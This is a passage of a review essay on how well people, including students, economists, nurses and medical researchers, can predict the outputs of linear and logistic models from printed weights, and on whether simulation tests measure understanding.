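| Wine | Weights | No significant difference | 72.3% |

People who could see a tree did better on the mushroom data than people who could see weights, as in Slack and colleagues' worksheet study. On the wine data, people working from memory did better if they had learned the weights rather than the tree. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the weights suited the wine data because its relationships were closer to linear. They found no significant effect of complexity, which they varied for the weights by using either three or six.

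Hiding the tree lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, while hiding the weights made no detectable difference. The researchers conclude that people can internalise weights more easily than trees. But hiding the weights would also make little difference if people hardly used them when they were visible. Participants could learn from the network's answers that wines high in alcohol tended to be Type 2, whether or not they saw a weight for alcohol. The experiment had no group that never saw an explanation, so it can't show how much of the 65.6% or 72.3% accuracy was due to the weights. In the apartment experiments, people who couldn't see inside the model learned to predict its answers fairly well from examples alone.

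Changing the network's answer was harder. On the wine data, participants succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a tree. On the mushroom data, the researchers found no significant difference. A person can calculate the necessary change in a feature by dividing the total by that feature's weight. One student in the think-aloud study had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for the mushroom's height, so the height had to fall by a little over 3. Others estimated the change by eye or repeated what they had done on an earlier trial.

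The 340 participants did not report how they made their predictions. To infer their strategies, the researchers built a computer simulation of a person choosing between calculation and feature attribution, and fitted it to each participant's answers. For wine, the fitted simulation mostly used feature attribution, which was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% for calculation. For mushrooms, it used calculation more often, which was right 62.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% for feature attribution. The researchers' explanation is that the wine data has larger numbers, which are harder to add mentally.

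The simulation's overall accuracy correlated strongly with people's (0.91) across the 12 combinations of data, explanation and visibility. This is indirect evidence about people's strategies, because the researchers trained the simulation to favour whichever strategy best balanced accuracy and time. The 48.1% is also suspiciously low for a strategy based on the real weights. The published formula for approximate calculation adds up the products but doesn't include the constant. In the invented example, leaving out the −20.5 would make every wine Type 2, which would be right half the time. If the simulation also left out the constant, its result is weak evidence about people who included it.

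### Predicting the network or predicting its surrogate

The weights came from the surrogate, but participants were scored on whether they matched the network's answer. The researchers chose trials so that the two models agreed on 90% of them, so someone who did the arithmetic perfectly would have scored 90%.

The researchers did not report how often people matched the surrogate. They considered this redundant because the surrogate's agreement with the network was fixed, but that agreement only limits how far apart the two match rates can be. People who matched the network on 65.6% of trials could have matched the surrogate on anywhere from 55.6% to 75.6%. The figure would be about 70% if they were equally likely to follow the surrogate whether or not it agreed with the network. People could therefore probably use the weights slightly better than the table suggests.

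The two scores can differ more when people try to change the answer. The instructions asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, and a change just large enough to flip the surrogate's answer may not flip the network's. In the fitted simulation, dividing the total by a weight flipped the surrogate's answer on 69.5% of the mushroom trials but the network's on only 48.9%. This simulation suggests that the surrogate, rather than people's reasoning, caused some of their failures.

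### Remembering a linear formula

In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) tested memory for weights more directly. Their 160 online participants predicted the prices an AI system would give to 30 houses, based on the number of bathrooms, living area, grade and age. Another 336 people failed the screening questions, so the results cover only people who had shown they could read the display.

The AI system was too complex to show, so participants again saw a surrogate, this time a linear regression. The researchers compared four versions:

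- one set of weights for all houses
- separate sets for houses below and above 2,500 square feet
- one basic set, with adjustments for the larger houses (the "incremental" version)
- a new set of weights for each house

For each house, participants first estimated the price with the weights hidden. They then saw the weights, the products and the surrogate's total, and estimated again. Finally they saw the AI system's price.

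| Surrogate | Average error from memory | Average error with weights and total visible |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | $270,100 | $145,100 |
| The other three versions | $172,600 | $66,000 |

People working from memory with one set of weights were wrong by nearly half the average house price of $589,800. Part of the error came from the surrogate, because one set of weights could not reproduce the AI system's prices accurately. In the researchers' own tests, the surrogate's prices were off by an average of $54,300 for smaller houses and $107,000 for larger ones. The experiment used equal numbers of each, so copying the total from the screen would have given an average error of about $81,000. Participants did much worse, even though the arithmetic had been done for them. Perhaps they adjusted the total because they had often seen it be wrong, and their adjustments made it less accurate.

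Participants also had to estimate the surrogate's total from memory, which is a better test of whether they could apply the weights. People with separate or incremental weights had an average error of $134,200, compared with $231,600 for those with one set of weights or a new set for each house. Bo and colleagues had expected people with one set to do best because they had the fewest numbers to remember.

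At the end, participants typed in the weights they remembered. The groups were about equally accurate on most weights, but people who had seen the incremental version were about $456,000 closer on the constant than people who had seen a single set or a new set for each house. The constant in the single set was −$1,040,000.

An error in the constant shifts every prediction by the same amount. If the second group had used the constants they typed in, their estimates of the total should have been off by at least $456,000 on average, unless errors in their other weights compensated. Their actual error was about half that, so they had probably learned typical prices and were adjusting from those instead of calculating with the formula.

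### Knowing the weights and applying them

Work by Hammond and Summers (1972) helps to explain such results. In *Cognitive Control*, they argued that good judgement requires both knowledge of how the cues relate to the answer and control over how one applies it. Someone may know that living area matters most and still give it more attention for one house than for the next.

Psychologists measure the two separately by finding the weighted sum that best fits a person's own answers. When the model is itself a weighted sum, the correlation between a person's predictions and the model's outputs is

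r = G × R.

G measures the person's knowledge and is the correlation between their fitted sum and the model's output. R measures their consistency and is the correlation between the same sum and their actual answers.

Suppose one person uses the right weights (G = 1) but makes frequent slips (R = 0.8). Another gives too much weight to bathrooms (G = 0.8) but does so consistently (R = 1). Both people's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the model's. Showing the weights could help the second person, but the first needs help with the arithmetic, such as a calculator.

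None of the experiments on printed weights described so far reports these two quantities. Bo and colleagues asked people to type in the weights, which tests whether they know them, but people's answers may clearly reflect a weight that they can't state. Rawshan and colleagues have 40 predictions from each participant, enough to roughly estimate the weights each person used.

Feedback may also have made people less consistent. In *Negative Effects of Outcome-Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (1973), Hammond, Summers and Deane found that people who had been told how a task worked could do worse if they also saw the correct answer after each judgement. The answers in such tasks vary partly at random, so people who react to each one drift away from a correct rule. Participants in the two surrogate experiments were in a similar position, because the network's answer contradicted the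 wine or mushroom weights for one prediction in ten, and the house-price surrogate was rarely exact. Testing a group without feedback would show whether this mattered.

### Expecting a straight line

People who learn a relationship from examples tend to assume it is a straight line. Brehmer (1974), in *Hypotheses about Relations between Scaled Variables in the Learning of Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, found that learners usually try a rising line first, then a falling one, and only later consider curves. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, arranged participants in chains, with each person learning a relationship from the previous person's answers. Most chains ended near a rising straight line, even when the first person had learned a curve or a random pattern.

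People can expect a curved relationship when they know the subject. Before their main experiment, Bo and colleagues interviewed 14 students about the house-price displays, and most preferred weights that varied between houses. One said that extra living area should add less to the price of a house that was already large. But people can't work out the shape of a logistic function from what they know about houses.

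People are right to expect a straight-line relationship from a linear model. Their errors should then come from not knowing the weights or applying them inconsistently, and a display that does the arithmetic should remove most of these errors if people trust it. Expecting a straight line also does little harm with a logistic regression when people only have to predict which class the model will choose, because they don't need the logistic curve for that.

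Assuming that probability rises in a straight line with the score should do much more harm when people estimate the size of a change. Someone who assumes this will give the same answer whatever the starting probability, as if Alice's and Bob's risks had to rise by the same amount. The mistake would barely lower the correlation between predicted and true probabilities. If a model's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, straight-line estimates of the probability will still have a correlation of about 0.94 with the true values.

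This prediction remains largely untested for people who read logistic weights. Rawshan and colleagues asked participants only to predict the class. Bo and colleagues chose house prices partly because a logistic model's effects get smaller at high and low probabilities. Dervovic and colleagues asked practitioners about the same step from two starting points, but did not give them the formula or publish results for each item.

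Researchers could test this directly by giving people the formula and asking how much one fixed step changes the output from starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. People who expect a straight line would give three similar answers, while those who understand the curve but apply it inconsistently would tend to give their largest answer at 0.50, and their answers would vary a lot when they repeated the task.

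## Do trained professionals handle linear formulas better?

Apart from the bank's AI practitioners, most people in these experiments were students or online workers, and some may have struggled because they had never learned what a weight is. Economists, nurses and medical researchers work with linear formulas or their results. Researchers have tested all three groups on different skills, but none of the tests exactly matched the task of working out a model's output from its weights.

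### Economists and a regression with one feature

In *The illusion of predictability* (2012), Soyer and Hogarth asked 257 academic economists about a linear regression with one feature. A person could choose to increase the feature, X, at a cost, and the output, Y, was their payoff. The weight was 1.001 and the constant was 0.32, so choosing an X of 20 gave a predicted payoff of about 20.3. Their earlier working paper, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), describes the study in more detail.

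Actual payoffs varied around the prediction, and the gap between an actual payoff and the prediction is called a *residual*. The economists could work out how large the residuals usually were because they knew that payoffs had a standard deviation of 40.78 and that the model accounted for half of the variance (R² = 0.50). The residuals therefore had a standard deviation of 40.78 × √0.50, or about 29. With residuals that large, someone with a predicted payoff of 20.3 has only about a 76% chance of getting more than zero.

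The survey had four questions:

1. How large must X be for a 95% chance of a payoff above zero?
2. How large must X be for a 95% chance of a higher payoff than someone whose X is 0?
3. If X is 1, how likely is a payoff above 0.936, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the weight?
4. If X is 1, how likely is a payoff above 1.001, the weight itself?

For the first question, the predicted payoff must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, because 95% of a bell curve lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. Solving 0.32 + 1.001X = 1.645 × 29 gives an X of about 47. The second question involves two people's residuals, whose difference has a standard deviation of about 41, so the answer is about 67. The answers to the last two questions are 51% and 50%, because a few hundredths of a point hardly matter when residuals are typically around 29.

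Soyer and Hogarth assigned the economists to six conditions. Three used this model, and the other three used one with a looser fit (R² = 0.25), for which the first two answers are about 82 and 116. For each model, one group saw the usual regression table, another saw that table with a scatter plot and the standard deviation of the residuals, and a third saw only the scatter plot. The table below shows how many people in each group badly underestimated the uncertainty.

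| What the economists saw | R² | Question 1: X below 10 | Question 2: X below 10 | Question 3: above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression table | 0.50 | 72% | 68% | 60% |
| Regression table | 0.25 | 67% | 70% | 63% |
| Table, plot and residual size | 0.50 | 61% | 67% | 63% |
| Table, plot and residual size | 0.25 | 41% | 47% | 49% |
| Plot only | 0.50 | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Plot only | 0.25 | 7% | 15% | 7% |

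The table shows only rates of gross error, so it does not count an answer of 20 to the first question, although that answer is also far off.

Most economists who saw only the table for the better-fitting model thought that any small positive X would give a 95% chance of a positive payoff. With an X of 10, the actual chance is about 64%. They seem to have read the weight correctly, since the predicted payoff, 0.32 + 1.001X, is positive for every positive X, but they treated the predicted payoff as the one that would occur.

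Most people's answers to the third question were above 80%, which suggests they thought the uncertainty lay in the true value of the weight. If that were the only uncertainty, the chance of exceeding the lower end of the weight's confidence interval would be 97.5%. The same reasoning gives the correct answer to the fourth question, 50%, so although at least 84% of every group got it right, that doesn't show they had taken the residuals into account.

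The main difficulty in this survey was therefore residual uncertainty rather than computing a *fitted value*, the output that a regression gives for an input. No question asked for a fitted value alone, so the survey doesn't show how accurately respondents could compute one. But an economist who failed the first question could still have done well in a forward simulation, where the fitted value is the correct answer.

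### Tables, graphs and the commentaries

The economists who saw only the scatter plot did best, although many of them complained that they could not answer without the weights. They finished in about six minutes on average, compared with about eleven for those who saw only the table. With a scatter plot, readers can answer the first question by finding the point beyond which nearly all the dots lie above zero. This is only so easy with one feature. With eight features, there is no single plot to read, and a reader who needs the model's exact output still needs the weights.

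Soyer and Hogarth report in their 2012 abstract that adding graphs to the table did not improve people's answers. That fits the results for the model with an R² of 0.50. But for the model with the lower R², the share of people who gave too small an X on the first question fell from 67% to 41% with graphs, and they call the differences between those two groups significant in the working paper. Perhaps people found the wider scatter of dots harder to ignore.

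Only 9% of the economists contacted completed the survey. Among those who opened it, about 40% finished in the plot-only groups and about 31% in the others. If the people who gave up on the harder versions were less confident, the real gap between tables and plots would be even larger, but the researchers could not check this.

The journal published several commentaries on the study. Armstrong's *Illusions in Regression Analysis* (2011) accepts the findings and suggests that statistical software should by default report how accurately a model predicts data it was not fitted to. Users could still get the usual regression statistics by clicking a button with a warning label next to it. Armstrong notes that Ord, another commentator, also regrets that few packages help users test their forecasts. Ziliak's *Visualizing uncertainty* (2012) is another commentary, and Soyer and Hogarth replied in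 *Response to Commentaries on 'The illusion of predictability'* (2012). In the working paper, they proposed publishing graphs alongside the statistics, with an online simulator where readers could try different values of X.

Armstrong also recommends replacing significance tests with confidence intervals. He cites an experiment in which 95% of the researchers who thought in terms of intervals interpreted some results correctly, compared with 40% of those who relied on significance. But the economists' third question printed the confidence interval for the weight, and most people who had the regression table used that interval to answer a question about payoffs. The interval shows how precisely the researchers estimated the weight, but it doesn't measure how much individual outcomes vary.

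Zhang, Heck and colleagues later ran three preregistered, randomised experiments on this confusion for *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*. They conclude that even experts mistake precise estimates for predictable outcomes.

### Adding up points on a hospital ward

Nurses often compute a score themselves, using a formula they know. Many hospitals use *early warning scores* to spot patients whose condition is getting worse. A nurse measures several vital signs, looks up the points for each one on a chart, and adds them. This is like calculating a linear score, except that the nurse looks up each term instead of multiplying. The points are small whole numbers, so the arithmetic is about as easy as it could be.

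*'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients on a surgical ward in Oxford. Each set should have included heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Staff gave each sign points and added them up, and a patient needed attention if any one sign earned 3 points or the total reached 4. The staff had been trained on the system and had used it for more than a year. Research nurses transcribed every paper chart twice, and the researchers compared the staff's points and totals with the correct ones.

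About 78% of the sets had all five measurements and all the points filled in. Clifton and colleagues report that 16.2% of these complete sets had wrong points for at least one vital sign and that 15.9% had a wrong total. They counted a total as wrong whenever it differed from the fully correct score, so a nurse who looked up the wrong points and then added them correctly was counted as making both kinds of error. Their conclusion that errors in assigning points and errors in adding them up were equally common relies on this overlapping count. Subtracting their published counts separates the two kinds of error.

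| Complete observation sets | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All points and the total correct | 10,867 | 83.1% |
| All points correct, total wrong | 98 | 0.7% |
| Some points wrong, total correct anyway | 128 | 1.0% |
| Some points wrong, total wrong | 1,986 | 15.2% |

When the points were right, staff got the total wrong less than 1% of the time. Some of the 1,986 sets in the last row may also contain an addition mistake, but there is no reason to think many do. Nearly all the errors were in looking up the points. Clifton and colleagues mention an earlier study that also found mostly look-up errors, with an overall error rate of 36%.

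Even the 16.9% overall error rate is misleadingly low, because most patients were stable. More than half of the complete sets were in runs of at least three zero totals, and only 3.0% of those sets had errors. The error rate in the other complete sets was about 35%. It was highest, at 55.3%, in the first set after a run of zeros, when a patient may be starting to deteriorate.

The staff's decisions, like the yes-or-no answers in Slack and colleagues' worksheet study, need careful interpretation. The staff's scores led to the correct alert status in 96.8% of complete sets, but someone who never raised an alert would have been right in 92.4%. They failed to trigger an alert in 30% of the 994 complete sets that should have triggered one.

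Missing data caused separate problems that skill with the formula could not fix. Staff left temperature out of 11.4% of all sets but recorded each of the other signs more than 97% of the time. Incomplete sets were twice as likely as complete ones to contain measurements that should have triggered an alert, and the staff's scores missed 39% of those alerts.

Clifton and colleagues suspect that some of the errors reflected good judgement. When staff wrongly recorded an alerting score, the patient's next set of observations called for an alert 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% after a correct score that raised no alert. When staff missed an alert, the next set was more likely to be normal than after a correct alert. The researchers infer that nurses noticed changes in a patient before the score reflected them. A simpler explanation is that many of these patients were borderline. A small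 mistake is most likely to change the alert status when the true total is just above or below the threshold, and a patient at 3 points is more likely to reach 4 next time than a patient at 0. Comparing patients with the same true total would show whether the nurses' judgement added any information.

Other hospitals have found similar problems. The systematic review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* includes a study in which staff miscalculated the score for 18.9% of patients. It also covers a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses arrived at the correct score, partly because only 53% of them measured the breathing rate. According to *AutoPEWS*, audits at a children's hospital frequently found hand-calculated scores that did not match the vital signs on the chart.

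These nurses were looking after several patients at once, unlike someone filling in an online survey. But a busy ward can't fully explain the errors, because Clifton and colleagues also cite high error rates from a classroom exercise in which nursing staff copied vital signs from a list onto a chart. Most of the mistakes came before the final addition, when staff had to turn each measurement into its contribution to the total. In a linear model, that step is a multiplication, often with decimals and negative numbers. The results suggest that trained readers of a printed linear model would have more trouble with this step than with the addition.

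### Reading odds ratios

Medical researchers usually see the results of a logistic regression as *odds ratios*. An odds ratio is e raised to the power of the weight, like the factor of 5 that applied to both Alice and Bob. It is above 1 when the weight is positive and below 1 when the weight is negative.

Mavros, Alexiou and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding of Statistical Terms Routinely Used in Meta-Analyses*, surveyed 315 people who had written biomedical papers. One question described trials that compared a new drug with an old one for curing an infection. The combined odds ratio was 0.61 (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.91), so the odds of a cure were lower with the new drug. In a logistic regression with a feature equal to 1 for the new drug and 0 for the old one, the weight would be ln(0.61), or −0.49. Participants only had to say which drug was more effective, not by how much, and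 51.1% got it right.

Participants did even worse on a question that didn't involve odds, so the difficulty of thinking about odds may not be the only problem. In this question, patients on a new drug stayed in hospital 2.63 days longer on average, reported as a "weighted mean difference" with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 5.04. Only 40.6% of participants correctly answered that the new drug went with longer stays. A mean difference works like a weight in a linear regression, and participants only had to read its sign. Perhaps many didn't know which drug's average the researchers had subtracted from the other's. With the odds ratio, some may have assumed that a number below 1 is good, as it would be if the outcome were death instead of a cure. The median participant spent under three and a half minutes on the whole questionnaire, so some errors may be due to haste.

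The question most often answered correctly, at 71.4%, is a poor test. It gave a risk ratio (one group's risk divided by the other's) of 1.05 for kidney damage, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 2.19, and the researchers counted "the two drugs are equally harmful" as the correct answer. But that interval is compatible with the new drug halving the risk or doubling it, so a reader could reasonably have chosen "I am not sure", which counted as wrong.

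The size of an odds ratio is harder to read than its direction, and people often mistake it for a risk ratio. With the odds ratio of 5, Alice's risk becomes about 3.6 times as high and Bob's only 2.5 times as high. Reading "five times the odds" as "five times as likely" is nearly right only when the starting risk is very low. At a starting risk of 1%, for example, the outcome becomes about 4.8 times as likely.

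The review *Odds Ratio or Prevalence Ratio?* checked for this mistake in 56 veterinary papers, 54 of which used logistic regression. It considered it inappropriate to describe an odds ratio using "risk", "probability" or "more likely". In 47 of the papers, the outcome affected more than 10% of the animals or herds, so the difference between the odds ratio and the prevalence ratio could matter.

People can also interpret a ratio without being able to calculate one. In *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development*, 32 of 64 participants correctly interpreted a risk ratio, but only 16 of 65 could calculate one for deaths under two treatments. Some doctors know that they have trouble with ratios. In *Awareness, attitudes, barriers, and knowledge about evidence-based medicine among family physicians*, 56% of the Croatian family doctors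 surveyed claimed at least a basic understanding of odds ratios, the lowest figure for any term listed. They rated their own understanding, so the share who could have answered a question correctly may well be different.

### Does more expertise help?

Comparing people within a profession gives some idea of what training does. Soyer and Hogarth found no relation between economists' accuracy and either their academic rank or how often they used regression. Among economists who saw the regression table, with or without a plot, 38% of those who never used regression answered correctly, compared with 42% of those who always used it.

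An economist's field made more difference. Of the 49 who listed econometrics (the statistical branch of economics), 51% answered correctly, compared with about 29% of everyone else, based on the published counts. Financial economists (only 16 people) and statisticians (only 11) also did better than average. These fields deal directly with how much outcomes vary, which is what the survey tested. Using regression for other purposes, such as checking whether a variable has a significant effect, apparently gives people little practice at judging that variation.

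The medical evidence is mixed. Mavros and colleagues found that clinicians answered 2.27 of four questions correctly on average, compared with 1.83 for non-clinicians, but both groups consisted of published researchers. In *Critical Care Nurses Inadequately Assess SAPS II Scores of Very Ill Patients*, intensive-care nurses overestimated low scores and underestimated high scores on a scale of illness severity. Their errors were unrelated to the nurse characteristics that the study recorded.

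Evidence about data scientists who use additive models every week would be closer to the original question. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) recruited seven people who build such models at work and had them try a tool for editing the models' curves. But it assessed whether they found the tool usable and helpful, not how accurately they read the curves.

None of these studies gave professionals and lay people the same weights and the same questions. Comparing scores between studies doesn't show which group does better, because the tasks differed. The bank's practitioners had to judge the size of a change without the formula, while Slack and colleagues' online participants had the formula and only had to choose a class. A fair comparison would give both groups the same logistic regression, formula and calculator, and score direction, class and size separately. It should also record how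 often each professional converts log-odds to probabilities, since the economists' results suggest that practice at the specific skill matters more than seniority or general experience with regression.

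## Does a simulation score measure understanding of the model?

If that comparison showed that professionals predict a logistic regression's output more accurately than lay people do, it would still be unclear whether the professionals understand the model better. A person can calculate an output without understanding it, or understand the model but calculate poorly.

### In favour of the score

The correct answer to a simulation question is the model's output, so two researchers who mark the same responses get the same score. A model can also fail the test even if its makers call it interpretable. Lipton complained about claims of interpretability that don't define the term, and such claims can't be refuted.

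In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) gives reasons to take prediction seriously. He argues that understanding a model requires knowing, to some extent, what it does, and that people need this knowledge before they can understand why the model behaves that way. He also distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding. People can teach one another real understanding, and they can check it, for example with a simulation test.

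Some people need to be able to simulate a model. The defence attorney in Slack and colleagues' example has to work out the client's risk score as part of the job. If the attorney's answer differs from the number in the court file, either the attorney has made a mistake or the file is wrong.

### Calculating without understanding

Räz borrows two proposals from the philosophy of science about what it means to grasp a model. The first is that people grasp a model to the extent that they can reason about it, manipulate it and infer what would happen under other conditions. What-if questions test something close to this. The second is that people grasp a model when they can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating. A worksheet can't test this, because a participant can fill in every blank correctly without anticipating anything.

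In the earlier example, the risks for Alice, Bob and the third person start at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.90. One reader might see that all three face the same change and immediately predict that Bob's risk will rise most and the third person's least, but be unable to give the figures. Another might use a calculator to get all three rises right without knowing why they differ. A test that asks for exact answers would give the second reader full marks and the first none.

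Software makes this problem worse. Slack and colleagues' definition of simulatability rules out using a computer, yet their worksheet told participants that they could do the last step, which involved an awkward exponential, by typing an expression into Google's search bar. That was sensible, but if people may use a search engine for one step, they could use a spreadsheet for all of them, and then almost anyone could simulate a large neural network. Banning software has the opposite drawback, since a person who understands the model perfectly may still multiply two decimals incorrectly.

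A researcher can reduce both problems by recording people's working on a worksheet. Someone who writes down one wrong product and does everything else correctly has made a slip, while someone who adds the weights together before multiplying has not understood the procedure. The researcher can tell them apart by the steps they filled in, but not by their final yes or no answer.

Räz lists several properties that make linear models easy to grasp, including that the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere. This suggests that a researcher studying logistic regression would do better to ask whether a one-step change in a feature will raise two people's risks by the same amount, without asking for any numbers.

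### How much did the explanation help?

People may also predict a model well for reasons unrelated to the explanation they are shown. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test to isolate the explanation's contribution. In it, 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of neural networks. The networks classified film reviews as positive or negative and people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

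LIME, one of the five kinds of explanation tested, is close to a printed linear model. It fits a small weighted sum to the network's behaviour around one input and shows the weights, the constant and the resulting prediction.

Hase and Bansal introduced four controls:

- Students studied explanations of some inputs and predicted others. LIME prints its prediction, so a student tested on the same input could simply copy it.
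- They first made predictions after seeing examples without explanations, which gave a baseline.
- The networks were wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who guessed the true answer would score only 50%.
- Students had to answer every question. An explanation that applied to only a few inputs could not look good because people had skipped the rest.

In a second test, a what-if task, students could look at the explanation of the original input while answering questions about the altered one.

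Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output 63% of the time on the reviews and 71% on the income data. Without this baseline, all of that accuracy would have been attributed to the explanations. LIME added about 11 percentage points on the income data, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20, but only 1 point on the reviews. A method that compares each input with a similar known case added nearly 10 points on the altered inputs. None of the other methods had a clear effect.

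This is weak evidence that any of the explanations worked. Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses in two ways and made 20 comparisons, so one might well have been significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Practice could also have improved the students' second predictions, because they had spent more time with the same material and no group made a second attempt without explanations. But it probably had little effect, since most methods produced no clear improvement.

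When weights only approximate a model, a person can use them correctly and still predict the wrong answer. For example, the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the network's answer changed from positive to negative. LIME's explanation had a constant of 0.91 and gave the altered words weights below 0.04, so a student who used it properly would have expected no change and been marked wrong. This can't happen when the weights are the model's own, which is one reason simulation is a cleaner test for real linear models.

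### Accurate predictions from the wrong rule

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's predictions with their descriptions of the rule behind them. The 200 online participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They each saw a series of jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would call each line Class A or Class B. The "AI" was a fixed rule the researchers invented. A line was Class A if a certain stretch contained an added peak, and Class B if it contained an added valley.

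The rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so participants needed a coloured band to highlight the important stretch. The band showed them where to look but not which class to choose. For one group it covered exactly the right stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the band overlapped that stretch. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without it.

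| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More correct explanations helped overall, but not at every step. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 85%, and the results ruled out a further drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of nearly 15 points to a gain of about 2.

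Participants' scores were also split in a way the averages don't show. With a perfectly placed band, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many others stayed near chance. Slack and colleagues' worksheet data suggested a similar split.

Only 12 of those 23 accurate participants could name the rule. Nine named something else, such as the line's overall trend, and two reported no pattern or described only the coloured band. These 11 are unlikely to have succeeded by luck, since a person guessing on every trial has only about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. Baer and colleagues suggest that they either learned to use the band without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule or couldn't put what they knew into words.

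Some people also named the rule but still scored low. With 85% overlap, 9 of the 17 people who named it scored below 80%. Some may have applied it correctly to a stretch that was slightly out of place, so their scores would understate what they knew. Others may have known less than they were credited with, because a brief mention of "peaks" counted as naming the rule.

The same mismatch could occur when the weights are printed. Someone who has learned typical prices from examples may predict a model's output fairly well while remembering its weights wrongly. Asking for the rule as well as the prediction would reveal this, if the researcher allows for people who find the rule hard to describe.

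### Why not just ask people?

Asking people whether they understand seems to be a worse measure of understanding than a simulation score, which is itself imperfect. Hase and Bansal's students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer, and the study found no evidence that these ratings predicted accuracy. A rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on the reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on the income data. Hase and Bansal don't claim that there is no link, and their data can't exclude a gain of five points for each step on the scale, which would be a considerable effect.

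In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people with a perfectly placed band agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of people with 70% overlap and 37% of people with 55% overlap, although these groups predicted barely better than chance. Correlations between ratings and accuracy were weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43) when the band was perfectly placed, and mostly close to zero otherwise. People's confidence was therefore least informative about their accuracy when the explanation was faulty and they most needed a warning.

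The bank's practitioners made the opposite mistake, since most did not notice that they were doing better with the linearised model.

### Simulation and real decisions

Simulation is usually a *proxy task*, a stand-in for the decision a researcher cares about. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warn against relying on proxy tasks or people's own ratings. Baer and colleagues accept that success on a proxy task may not carry over to decisions people make with an AI's help, but they defend prediction as a minimal requirement. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict a model in a controlled experiment.

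That defence works best when a person has to know what the model would do, as the attorney does. In many workplaces the software displays the prediction, so people only have to decide whether to accept it. People can be good at simulating a model but worse at judging its predictions. Those who saw two weights simulated the apartment model best but were worse at correcting its errors.

European law offers another view of what an explanation is for. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided Case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her data, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different personal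 data would have changed the result could be enough.

That suggestion is close to a what-if task, except that the company does the calculation and gives the customer the answer. The judgment doesn't settle whether a formula with two or three weights would be too complex. But if AI practitioners often can't tell how much one change in the input shifts a small logistic regression's prediction, a lender can hardly assume that its customers will work it out from the weights.

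### Correct arithmetic, meaningless weights

A person may simulate a linear model perfectly and still learn something false about the world from its weights. Lipton's vaccination example showed one way this can happen. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows another, which arises when two features carry nearly the same information.

Their simplest case has two features, which they rescale, along with the outcome, to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the features have a correlation of r with each other, and correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the outcome, the weights are

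w₁ = (r₁ − r × r₂) / (1 − r²) and w₂ = (r₂ − r × r₁) / (1 − r²).

When r is close to 1, the denominator is close to 0, so a tiny difference between r₁ and r₂ can produce large weights with opposite signs. In the invented example below, r is 0.95 and r₁ is 0.60. The rows could come from two small samples of the same population.

| r₂ | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | Prediction when both features are 1 |
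|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.72 | 0.56 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

Feature 2 is positively correlated with the outcome in both samples, but its weight is negative in the model fitted to the first. The two models make nearly the same predictions because the two features usually rise and fall together. A participant could get a perfect simulation score on either model, but form opposite beliefs about feature 2's effect depending on which model they saw.

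Sharma and colleagues found both problems in real data. They used 81 features of a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature below which it becomes a superconductor. When they refitted the model to repeated samples of 810 materials, many weights varied by at least their average size. With samples 20 times as large, the weights stabilized, and the model explained about 74% of the variation in materials it had not been fitted to. But two nearly interchangeable features, the ordinary mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses, still had weights with opposite signs.

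*Ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, made the weights more stable and mostly removed these reversals. But Sharma and colleagues warn that the choice of penalty size can drastically change the pattern of weights while the predictions stay almost the same. They conclude that choosing fewer, less redundant features is the more promising remedy.

A simulation score can still be evidence that someone understands a model. Räz distinguishes this from using the model to understand something about the world, and simulation isn't evidence of that. But redundant features make some what-if questions artificial. For example, a question that raises the mean atomic mass while holding the geometric mean fixed has a definite answer, but the material it describes may not exist.

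### Language models as readers

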